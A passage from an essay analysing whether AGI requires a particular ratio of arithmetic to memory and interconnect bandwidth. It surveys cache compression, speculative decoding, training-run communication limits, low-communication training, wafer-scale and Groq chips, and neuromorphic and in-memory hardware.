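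DeepSeek's later models shrink the cache further. *DeepSeek-V4*, a Hugging Face post about the model, explains that some layers merge every four tokens' entries into one and then read only the most relevant entries, 1,024 of them in V4-Pro. Hugging Face puts the resulting cache at roughly 2% of what grouped-query attention with eight sets of keys and values would need. With 61 layers and 128 numbers in each key and value, that is about 5 KB per token instead of 250 KB. The memory left over on four Rubins could then hold about 70 million tokens of text, rather than 1.4 million. However, the model may overlook something it needed, and an average score may not reveal this.

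*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shares one cache among many layers and stores it at 4-bit precision. The network has two halves, and most of the prompt skips the full computation in the second. The model uses 8 billion weights for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. This saves arithmetic while the model reads the prompt (prefill), when processing power is scarce.

#### Guessing ahead

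Speculative decoding addresses the need to generate tokens one at a time. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. The large model accepts each predicted token with a probability that depends on the probabilities the two models assigned to it, and replaces the first one it rejects. The output provably has exactly the same distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

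Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. At an 80% rate, with five guesses at a time, the large model produces an average of 3.4 tokens each time the machine reads its weights. Running the small model takes time, which reduces the gain. In Erdil's calculations, the method makes Llama 3 70B about 66% faster at the same cost and doubles the speed of the 405B model. The method uses idle arithmetic units, so it helps less when a full batch already keeps them busy.

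#### Does a mind need a particular ratio?

Given these methods, intelligence probably doesn't require one particular ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. Language models with similar abilities place very different demands on the same chip, and their designers chose those demands partly to suit the chip. The leading companies also disagree about the best compromise. Epoch AI measured how response times grow with the length of the text and found that Anthropic's Claude models seem to avoid much of the quadratic growth in computation that appears in OpenAI's GPT models.

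Cannell's estimate assumes that a program must fetch a separate byte for nearly every operation. That was true of standard attention, and designers largely fixed this within a few years. But they were working with networks whose weights stay fixed while the model runs. Batching requires many users to share the same weights, so a system that learned separately from each user would lose much of the benefit. Speculative decoding relies on a smaller model that can usually predict the text, and fewer of its guesses might be accepted when the system is doing highly original work. Software has greatly widened the range of workable ratios for current models, but it may not do as much for an AGI that learns continually.

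### Feasibility, speed and cost

Low bandwidth slows these models but does not prevent them from running. Ma and Patterson list an ordinary flash card that holds 4 TB and reads at 4 GB/s. It could store all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a computer that read the active weights from it would generate a token about every nine seconds, far too slowly for conversation.

Today's chips can already run language models much faster than people speak. People speak at roughly four tokens a second, and one H100 can run a 70-billion-weight model at 48. Even a dense model that filled an H100's memory could run at about 41 tokens a second, and one that filled a Rubin's at about 67, because the chips can read their whole memory that many times a second. According to Epoch AI, 10 tokens a second used to be considered fast enough because people read at about that speed. Reasoning models have changed this, since a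 chain of thought 10,000 tokens long takes three and a half minutes at 48 tokens a second. No one knows how many tokens correspond to a minute of a scientist's thinking. One chip has ample bandwidth if the number is in the hundreds, but if it is in the tens of thousands, even Erdil's fastest arrangements are too slow, and shorter delays between chips would help more than extra memory bandwidth.

The imbalance matters most for cost. At $2 an hour, one person with an H100 to themselves would pay about $11.60 per million tokens from the 70-billion-weight model. A perfectly full batch would lower this to 4 cents. Realistic prices in Erdil's calculations are around 30 cents, so a lone user pays roughly 40 times the realistic price. That is still only $2 an hour for a system that writes 12 times as fast as a person talks.

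An AGI with unique weights would be in the position of that lone user. If its weights differed only slightly from those of other copies, an operator could store the differences as a short list of corrections and still batch the rest of the computation. If the differences were spread throughout the network, a system the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need at least ten H100s of its own, together costing about $20 an hour.

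## What large training runs show about bandwidth between processors

A few chips are enough to run a language model, but training one takes thousands. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. A single H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would need about 40,000 years to do that. Developers therefore spread each training run over many chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Unlike the spikes in a brain simulation, these results can travel in large messages, so the links can run near their full speed. The difficulty is the volume of data the chips have to exchange.

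In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, often several million tokens, and calculate the gradient, a list of how much to change each weight. They can work on the whole batch in parallel, but each step needs the weights from the step before.

### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each chip has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The chips add up their gradients at the end of the step. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers and passes its output to the chip with the next layers. In tensor parallelism, the chips split every weight matrix and combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications. Expert parallelism puts different experts in a mixture-of-experts model on different chips.

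The formulas below come from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). N is the number of chips, and width is how many numbers one layer passes to the next for each token. The example has eight chips, 100 layers, a width of 12,288, 121 billion weights, a batch of 4 million tokens, and two bytes per number. The expert row assumes a sparse model of the same width and depth that sends each token to one expert per layer.

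| Division | Numbers received per step, all chips | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 2 × batch × width × (N − 1) | 1.4 TB |
| Data | 2 × weights × (N − 1) | 3.4 TB |
| Expert | 2 × batch × width × (layers − 1) × (N − 1) ÷ N | 17 TB |
| Tensor | 4 × layers × batch × width × (N − 1) | 275 TB |

Eight H100s at their 16-bit peak would take about 366 seconds to do the arithmetic for this step. With tensor parallelism, each chip would have to receive about 94 GB/s during that time. The links inside an H100 server carry 450 GB/s each way, but each chip's connection to other servers carries only about 50 GB/s. This is why developers mostly keep tensor parallelism within a group of tightly linked chips.

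Pipeline parallelism sends the least data, but it can leave chips idle. If the whole batch passes through eight stages undivided, seven are always waiting. Developers split the batch into m pieces that follow one another through the N stages, which reduces the idle share to (N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + m), or 18% for eight stages and 32 pieces. Newer schedules can eliminate almost all the idle time. But each stage has to read its weights from memory again for every piece, so using more pieces increases memory traffic.

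Data parallelism works over slow links if the batch is large enough. For each weight, each copy of the model performs six operations per token and receives about four bytes per step. An H100 can do about 80,000 operations in the time its network connection takes to deliver four bytes, so each copy needs at least 13,000 tokens per step to keep its chips busy, whatever the size of the model. A batch of 4 million tokens can therefore support about 300 copies, and adding more would leave chips idle for part of each step. The threshold is about the same for Nvidia's Rubin, because 16-bit arithmetic and network bandwidth have both grown about fourfold since the H100.

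Large runs combine these methods. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, which used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 GPUs.

### Where the links start to limit training

Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run can get before the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. They assumed that a run has to finish in three months and that developers follow the "Chinchilla" rule of about 20 training tokens per weight.

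Under that rule, doubling the number of weights also doubles the amount of training text, so the total arithmetic quadruples and the developer needs four times as many chips to finish in the same time. But if the batch size stays the same, each step has only twice as much arithmetic, so each chip does half as much arithmetic per step. The chips then multiply smaller matrices and do fewer operations for each number they fetch from memory or from one another.

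Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run among a given number of GPUs. They set the limit on a run's size where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For H100s, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ for sparse ones. A dense run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would train about 13 trillion weights. With batches of 4 million tokens, it would need to complete a step every 0.12 seconds.

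The older A100 has higher limits, 3 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, because arithmetic speed improved more than memory and links did between the A100 and the H100. This directly supports the view that the ratios have been getting worse for very large runs. Finishing a run in the same time would take about three times as many A100s, however, so the A100 isn't a better buy.

Past this limit, a developer can still train larger models by paying for more idle chips. Delay sets a harder limit, because the steps have to happen in order and each involves a chain of multiplications, four per layer. The model must therefore satisfy:

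weights ≤ (training time × batch size) ÷ (80 × layers × delay)

The factor of 80 is the product of 20 training tokens per weight and four multiplications per layer. Assuming batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds per multiplication, Epoch AI estimates that the largest model that could be trained in three months would have about 400 trillion weights and require about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding more chips would not raise this limit.

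#### How much depends on the batch

Both limits grow with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so they depend heavily on the assumed batch size. Developers can't enlarge batches indefinitely, because each batch gives an estimate of the gradient, and beyond a "critical batch size" that estimate is already so accurate that more text barely improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this critical size grows slowly with the model. The table gives their limits for dense models on H100s under other assumptions, except for the 3 × 10³⁰ figure, which is Epoch AI's.

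| Change from the basic case | Efficient limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| All chips linked as fast as those in one server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both of these | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch sizes follow a rule published by Zhang and colleagues in 2024 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batch sizes follow a faster-growing rule from DeepSeek | 3 × 10³³ |

Bandwidth and delay have to improve together for a large gain. Larger batches could do more than either, without any new hardware.

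DeepSeek's training records suggest that the basic case assumes batches that are too small. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports 272.8 billion tokens a day and 19.9 seconds per step, which works out to 63 million tokens per batch. Zhang's rule predicts 27 million for a model trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V3. A batch of 63 million is about 16 times the 4 million in the basic formula, which raises the limit about 250-fold. The formula also divides by the model's sparsity, about 18 for DeepSeek-V3, so the net gain is about 14-fold, to roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This calculation is rough, and DeepSeek may have accepted some waste in return for larger batches. But DeepSeek-V3 is far smaller than the models the limit applies to, and larger models can generally use larger batches.

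### How close the runs of 2026 are

OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ operations to train GPT-6 Astra, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026). That is about a twentieth of the basic limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. At that pace, they would reach the limit in the second half of 2028.

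The data centres are on a similar schedule. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the site could do about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. If the basic case's assumption about batches is correct, the links between chips could therefore start to reduce efficiency within a couple of years.

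They may not matter for AGI even then. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is at most a two-hundredth of the limit, though a reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Byrnes's figures for the brain imply that it performs only about 6 × 10²² operations by adulthood. Links between processors would limit the training of human-level AGI only if it took far more computation than either example. Even then, cost might limit training first, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

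### What DeepSeek did with slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. Nvidia had cut the bandwidth of the links within each eight-chip server from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions. In practice a chip could send about 160 GB/s to others in its server and 40 GB/s to other servers.

The slow links affected the design of the model. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it needs so much bandwidth. Each layer has 256 experts spread over eight servers, and each token goes to eight experts. If those eight were on different servers, the chip would have to send the token over the slow network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The chip sends one copy to each server, and the faster internal links pass it on to the right experts. This at least halves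 the slow traffic in the worst case, but it sometimes rules out experts the model would otherwise have used.

Communication also took up processing power. During training, DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores to moving data, converting it between formats and adding up results. It sent tokens to their experts in 8-bit form to halve that part of the traffic. It also tested a more accurate compressed format but dropped it because converting the numbers could add 50% to 100% to the communication time.

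The chips still reached 39% to 44% of their 16-bit peak, depending on how one counts the attention step. These figures somewhat overstate how fully the chips were used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. The chips spent about 2 of the 19.9 seconds in each step waiting for other pipeline stages. DeepSeek therefore trained one of the best open models of 2024 with less than half the usual bandwidth inside each server, by changing the model and giving up some processor cores.

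DeepSeek's engineers want chipmakers to join the links inside and between servers into a single system, with a separate processor to handle communication. They also want network switches that can copy a message to several destinations, hardware that compresses data as it leaves the chip, shorter delays, and memory stacked on top of processors. Much of this would make better use of existing bandwidth.

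They do want more bandwidth for running the model. With one expert per chip and 32 tokens at a time, they calculate that a 50 GB/s network limits V3 to 67 tokens a second for each user, and that links of 900 GB/s each way would raise the limit to about 1,200. The higher figure doesn't include delay, which matters because each exchange would take only a few microseconds, and the engineers measured 3.3 microseconds to deliver even a tiny message over Nvidia's fast links. Including that delay would cut the limit to roughly 600.

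### Larger groups of linked chips

Chipmakers have responded by enlarging the group of chips that can communicate at full speed, often called a scale-up domain. Nvidia's fast links joined eight H100s in one server, and since 2024 they have joined 72 chips in a rack.

| Group | Chips | Link bandwidth per chip | Total link bandwidth | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.9 TB/s | 7.2 TB/s | 0.64 TB |
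| Blackwell rack | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 14 TB |
| Rubin rack | 72 | 3 TB/s | 216 TB/s | 21 TB |

The Rubin row uses Nvidia's reduced figure for each chip. For Nvidia's next generation, Rubin Ultra, heise online's *Kyber Rack* describes a design with 144 GPUs, each made of four processor chips.

Google can link its accelerators in much larger groups, of up to 9,216 Ironwood chips. Together these have about 1,800 TB of memory, 18 times what 10¹⁴ one-byte synapses would need. But each chip connects directly only to its neighbours, so a message to a distant chip has to pass through others.

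The Rubin rack has about 30 times the link bandwidth of the H100 server and 36 times the 16-bit arithmetic, so the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic has not improved. The rack does keep more of the traffic on fast links, because a developer can split each layer among 72 chips instead of eight and needs the slow network mainly to combine gradients.

Spreading a model's weights over enough chips also eases the memory bandwidth limit, because the weights can then all fit in the small, fast memory on the chips themselves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that joining H100 servers with links as fast as their internal ones would make this possible for very large runs. Delay would then become the main limit, at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by their simplified formula or 4 × 10²⁹ in their full simulation.

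### Training with far less communication

Another approach is to train copies of the model separately and synchronize them less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) did this with eight groups of chips at Google DeepMind. Each group starts with the same weights and takes many training steps on its own share of the text. It then sends the difference between its starting and finishing weights. The system averages these differences and uses the average as a gradient to update the shared weights. DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

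The original method still sends the whole model at once, so the links are idle most of the time and then overloaded. A later version sends the model in fragments at different times, while training continues. In the newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), the groups don't wait for one another either. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the result. This matters for very large machines because, if each chip fails once a year on average, a machine with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds.

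Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens and simulated failures at that rate. The decoupled version split the processors into eight groups and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth between them.

| Training method | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
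| Decoupled, no failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Ordinary, with failures | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled, with failures | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The differences in the scores are small and in both directions, so there is little sign that the method reduces quality. It can perform badly if it merges too few groups at a time. In a test on a mixture of faster and slower chips, using each group's update as soon as it arrived lowered the average vision score from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for other groups brought it back to 37.0.

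Other researchers have reduced the size of each message. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes SparseLoCo, in which each group sends only the largest changes to its weights, rounded to a few bits, and saves the rest to add to its next update. Sending about 3% of the values gave results nearly as good as ordinary training and better than DiLoCo. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over the internet using this method. Three percent of 72 billion values, at 14 bits each for the value and its position, is about 4 GB, which a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection could send in about five minutes.

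These results weaken the claim that training needs very fast links everywhere. But the 5-billion-weight run took only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, some 30,000 times less than GPT-6 Astra, and nobody has published a comparison at the largest scale. Low-communication training makes it practical to join distant data centres, but each centre still needs fast links inside. Each group of chips has to hold a whole copy of the model, and if the model is too big for one chip, the chips in the group have to exchange results at every layer.

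### Learning from one stream of experience

All these methods rely on having a lot of text to process at once. Byrnes expects an AGI to keep learning as it works, and such an AGI might lose the parallelism that lets today's machines tolerate slow links. This argument is based on the formulas for training, and no one has measured the effect.

If an AGI updated its weights after every 1,000 tokens of experience, adding copies of the model would be pointless, because each copy needs 13,000 tokens to keep an H100 busy while it exchanges gradients over the network. Splitting the model by layer wouldn't help much either, because there would be little work to send through the stages. The remaining option is to split each layer among many chips, which needs the most bandwidth and adds a delay at every layer.

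This would waste a lot of hardware, but it need not make the AGI slow. With 100 layers and 9 microseconds per multiplication, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The AGI could therefore update its weights after every token and still learn from up to about 280 tokens a second, 70 times the speed of human speech. At that rate, it could go through 20 years of experience in about three and a half months. Memory could be a tighter limit, because a brain-sized network that filled the memory of 350 Rubins would take about 30 milliseconds to read and write back every weight, allowing about 33 complete updates a second.

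An AGI might also avoid the problem by saving its experiences and learning from many of them together, perhaps while it is idle. Or a thousand copies could work on different tasks and merge what they had learned, as the groups in DiLoCo do. Douillard and colleagues found that their method was robust to differences in the data each group received, but all the groups were learning to predict text. It is much less clear that averaging would preserve a skill that only one copy had learned, from a single experience.

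## What machines built with a different balance have achieved

If a lack of bandwidth limits today's computers, machines with far more of it per operation should outperform them. Cerebras and Groq designed such processors, which keep a model's weights in memory on the chip, and by late 2026 companies were running large commercial models on them. Intel, IBM and others have built chips that imitate the brain more closely, but these have run only small models.

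### Memory on the chip itself

Chipmakers usually print dozens of identical blocks on a silicon wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras leaves 84 blocks joined, runs wires across the gaps, and sells the result as one chip, about 21.5 cm on a side. Half its area is SRAM, the fast on-chip memory. The current wafer, the WSE-3, first came in the CS-3 system. The CS-4, which Cerebras presented in August 2026, runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed. Groq's chips are ordinary in size and have only 500 MB of SRAM each, so Nvidia, which now sells them, links 256 in a rack called the Groq 3 LPX.

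The Cerebras figures below come from *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and its August sequel, *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026). The Groq figures come from ServeTheHome and NVIDIA. The last column shows each chip's operations per second divided by the bandwidth of its links to other chips.

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Balance (operations per byte) | Sweep time | Operations per byte sent to other chips |
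|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 208 (16-bit) | 15 ms | 1,330 |
| Cerebras CS-3, one wafer | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 0.74 (16-bit) | 0.002 ms | 104,000 |
| Cerebras CS-4, one wafer | 44 GB | 43,000 TB/s | 0.73 (16-bit) | 0.001 ms | 104,000 |
| Groq 3 LPX, 256 chips | 128 GB | 40,000 TB/s | 8 (8-bit) | 0.003 ms | 490 |

Cerebras advertises eight times as many operations per second, but that figure applies only if seven out of eight weights are zero and the chip can skip them.

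The wafer's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth is close to the one operation per byte that Cannell estimates for the brain. Multiplying a vector by a matrix of 16-bit weights also takes about one operation per byte, so in principle a wafer can keep its arithmetic units fully busy with a single user, while a GPU would need hundreds. This solves the memory bandwidth problem, but the wafer has by far the worst ratio of arithmetic to communication with other chips.

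### How much faster they are

In August 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times that of the Standard service, which implies about 54 tokens a second for Standard. OpenAI doesn't say what hardware Standard uses. Even if it uses GPUs, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, because an operator can make GPUs faster for each user by serving fewer users at once.

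Whole tasks speed up by less than token writing does. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports Cerebras's own test on GDP-Val, a set of tasks from professional work. The same model finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast on the wafers, with no loss of quality. If it wrote tokens 14 times as fast throughout, and everything else, such as waiting for software tools, took as long as before, then writing tokens took about 88% of the original time.

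StorageReview shows a test by the company Artificial Analysis in which a Groq 3 LPX generated 3,401 tokens a second with Google's Gemma 4 31B and a text of 100,000 tokens. That was about four times the speed of the nearest rival platform. At one byte per weight, a single Rubin could read Gemma's weights only about 620 times a second.

These gains are large, but much smaller than the difference in bandwidth. Cerebras advertises 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin but up to 30 times the speed of GPUs for each user, because reading weights no longer takes most of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller OpenAI model, runs on Cerebras at up to 2,000 tokens a second, or 500 microseconds per token. According to Xie and colleagues, it has the architecture of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses about 5 billion weights per token. At two bytes per weight, a wafer running at full bandwidth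 could read those in half a microsecond. Nearly all of the 500 microseconds must therefore go on other things, such as passing results between cores and between wafers, and waiting for one step to finish before the next can start. Erdil's calculations for GPUs also suggest that delay limits speed once bandwidth is plentiful.

GPUs have also been catching up through software. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, says that OpenAI got its newer model to write up to eight times as fast as in its Standard mode on ordinary Blackwell GPUs, partly by using its own models to improve the programs. Harris works for Nvidia and gives no speed in tokens per second, so the result can't be compared directly with Sol's 750. Still, it suggests that much of the new machines' advantage came from how operators had been using GPUs.

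Estimates that a wafer is 20 to 40 times faster than a GPU also need some caution. Xie and colleagues get that range by assuming that leading models run at about 2,000 tokens a second on the CS-3 and 4,000 on the CS-4, against a realistic 100 on Blackwell. OpenAI's published figure for Sol is well under half the 2,000 assumed for the CS-3.

### What the speed costs

SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit than the DRAM beside a GPU. Xie and colleagues estimate that around a million dollars buys one wafer-scale chip, 16 Nvidia GPUs or about 50 Groq chips. If the GPUs are Blackwell Ultras, with 288 GB and 8 TB/s each, the wafer-scale chip has about 160 times their combined bandwidth but a hundredth of their memory.

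The parts for a CS-3 and its helper computer cost about $450,000, of which the silicon wafer accounts for only about $20,000. Much of the rest goes to delivering 25 kilowatts of power to the wafer and removing the heat.

Large models therefore need many wafers. Four Rubins could hold the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but Xie and colleagues estimate that Cerebras would need about 20 wafers to run it with texts of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. That would cost over $20 million and use a megawatt of power.

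The wafers can't easily share work, either. The machine that prints them repeats the same pattern 84 times, so Cerebras would have to put communication circuits in every block, not just those at the edge. Most of the circuits would be useless in the middle of the wafer, where they would take up space and obstruct the internal wiring. With so little bandwidth between wafers, the only practical way to split a large model is pipeline parallelism, in which each wafer holds some of the layers. Twenty wafers then need at least 20 requests under way to stay busy, and each request needs memory for its own cache. As Xie, Nanos and Kan point out, this works against the wafer's main attraction, which was speed without many simultaneous users.

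Future wafers will not hold much more SRAM, because newer manufacturing processes barely shrink it. SRAM per wafer rose from 18 GB in the first generation to 40 GB in the second, but only to 44 GB in the third.

Whether this matters for AGI depends on how much a mind stores, which is disputed. If Byrnes's estimate of 10 GB is right, one wafer could hold four minds. Three wafers could hold one mind at his revised estimate of 100 GB. But at one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, a mind would fill about 2,300 wafers, which would cost over a billion dollars at half a million dollars each. Those wafers could read every synapse 480,000 times a second, whereas the brain uses each one about once a second at most. For a network of that size, the wafer's proportions are even worse than a GPU's, because it has far more bandwidth than the network needs and less memory per dollar.

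The machines look better for an AGI that learns as it works. SRAM can be rewritten as quickly as it can be read, and a wafer could in principle read and write back all its weights in a few microseconds. A system with unique weights couldn't share a batch with others, but it would lose much less efficiency on these machines than on a GPU. These estimates are calculated from specifications, though, and the published results are all for models whose weights stay fixed while they run.

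### How far the big companies have gone

In 2023 Cannell wrote that investors had wasted a lot of money on startups that hoped to escape the von Neumann bottleneck with more on-chip memory, and that Nvidia was smart enough to see why this didn't work yet. On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology and was hiring its chief executive and team. The licence is not exclusive, and CNBC put the price at $20 billion (Constellation Research, *Nvidia's Groq deal*, 2025). By August 2026 Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX was in full production (Hsiao, *Nvidia Groq 3 LPX enters full production for faster agentic AI inference*, 2026).

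OpenAI has gone furthest with Cerebras. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes Spark, released in February 2026, as the first GPT model that didn't run on Nvidia hardware. Under an agreement signed in December 2025, OpenAI will buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity by the end of 2028, with an option on another 1,250. OpenAI also has a financial interest in Cerebras, since Xie and colleagues report that it lent the company a billion dollars and could end up owning as much as 12% of it. Amazon and Oracle were already customers when Microsoft joined them in November, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026).

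None of these companies has given up GPUs. OpenAI chose Nvidia's chips for a later Ultrafast service, and Cerebras's shares fell 20% in a week. Sam Altman then publicly called Cerebras a close partner, according to a Chinese news report (杨, *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*). In November OpenAI took another 457 megawatts of AMD accelerators through a single supplier (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

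Vendors are increasingly combining the two kinds of machine. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia and Cerebras announced a joint system in which Nvidia GPUs read the prompt and Cerebras wafers write the answer. Nvidia similarly pairs its Groq racks with Rubin, and promises up to 35 times as much output per megawatt for very large models, though this is a sales projection. Buyers of a combined system have to fix the proportion of each machine in advance, whereas an owner of GPUs alone can reassign them between reading and writing. Xie and colleagues note that customers' needs have already shifted more than once, first towards writing, when reasoning models appeared, and then further as agents began to reuse text already processed.

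Judging by the market, there seem to be at least two right ratios, one for reading and one for writing.

### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic chips are modelled on the brain's organisation. Intel's Loihi 2 has 128 small cores and no large shared memory. Each core stores the neurons and synapses it simulates in its own SRAM. When a neuron fires, its core sends short messages to the cores that hold the receiving neurons, and idle cores use little power. SpiNNaker2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, is similar but uses 152 ordinary ARM processor cores per chip and adds some DRAM. Cannell thinks the brain's design is close to the best possible, but in 2023 still estimated that useful hardware of this kind was about a decade away.

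Intel delivered its largest system, Hala Point, to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. It has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel says it has 16,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth and can process 380 trillion synapses a second, which is nearly four times the 10¹⁴ signals a second that Byrnes and Cannell attribute to the brain. Like Cerebras, Intel used SRAM to get high bandwidth, which limited how much the system could store. Hala Point can store only about one synapse for every 800 in the brain, so matching the brain's capacity would take about 800 Hala Points and 2 megawatts.

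Neuromorphic chips have saved energy on small tasks. *Efficient Video and Audio Processing With Loihi 2* (Shrestha et al., 2023) reported improvements of orders of magnitude over conventional chips in energy multiplied by delay, on jobs such as removing noise from speech. Language is harder for these chips. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu et al., 2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights and, in results it called preliminary, reported up to three times the speed of a transformer on a small GPU, for half the energy. *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (Nazeer et al., 2023) reported accuracy equal to that of LSTMs, a type of network that transformers had displaced years earlier.

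IBM's NorthPole has come closest to running a useful general model. It descends from an earlier neuromorphic chip but does conventional low-precision arithmetic, with 224 MB of memory spread among its 256 cores. In 2024 IBM ran a model with 3 billion weights on 16 of these chips, taking under a millisecond per token. NorthPole produced 73 times as many tokens for the same energy as the GPU closest to it in speed. However, the GPU was at its least efficient in that comparison because few users shared each weight it read from memory. IBM later ran a model with 8 billion weights on a rack of 288 cards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 200 times as many weights, and no neuromorphic machine appears to have run a model that competes with the leading ones.

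#### The cortical microcircuit

Neuroscientists use a model by Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann as a standard test. It represents the cortex under about one square millimetre of surface, with some 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, and many groups have tried to run it as fast as possible. The model ought to favour neuromorphic hardware, because its wiring is sparse and irregular and wasn't designed to suit a GPU.

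| Machine | Year | Speed compared with real time | Energy per spike crossing a synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker (first generation) | 2018 | 20 times slower | 5.9 microjoules |
| Nvidia V100 GPU | 2018 | 1.8 times slower | 0.47 microjoules |
| SpiNNaker, new software | 2020 | equal | 0.60 microjoules |
| One AMD server, 128 cores | 2022 | 1.5 times faster | 0.33 microjoules |
| neuroAIx, 35 reprogrammable chips | 2023 | 20 times faster | 0.05 microjoules |

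Van Albada and colleagues made the first SpiNNaker measurement, and Rhodes and colleagues made the simulation twenty times faster by dividing the work differently among the same type of cores. Two years later, Kurth and colleagues (2022) beat both results with an ordinary server in *Sub-realtime Simulation of a Neuronal Network of Natural Density*. SpiNNaker's chips were about a decade older than the server's, so this isn't a fair comparison of the designs, but it does show that a specialised design can lose its advantage as mainstream chips improve.

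The last row shows a better result for specialized hardware. Kauth and colleagues (2023), who introduced neuroAIx, used chips whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture and connected them with a network that carries short messages with very little delay. Their machine was about 13 times as fast as the server and used about a seventh of the energy. Hardware built around communication can therefore clearly outperform a server on a program wired like the brain. But 300 million synapses is only about three millionths of the brain's total, and a larger network would put far more strain on the links between chips.

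### Computing inside the memory

Some designs compute where the weights are stored, so they don't fetch them at all. In the crossbar that Cannell describes, each weight is the conductance of a small device, and the currents through the devices do the multiplying and adding. IBM built one from phase-change memory, which uses a glassy material that conducts better as more of it crystallises. *A 64-Core Mixed-Signal In-Memory Compute Chip* (Le Gallo and colleagues, 2022) reports a measured efficiency of up to 9.8 trillion operations a second per watt. An H100's specifications imply about 2.8 trillion at 8 bits. The IBM chip classified small pictures with 93% accuracy.

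The chip holds only 4 million weights, though, so a model with 100 billion would need about 24,000 chips. Its currents are noisy and its conductances drift. It also needs converters to turn each current back into a number, and these take up space and use much of the energy that the analog design saves. Changing a weight is slow and wears out the device, which is a serious handicap for an AGI that learns continually.

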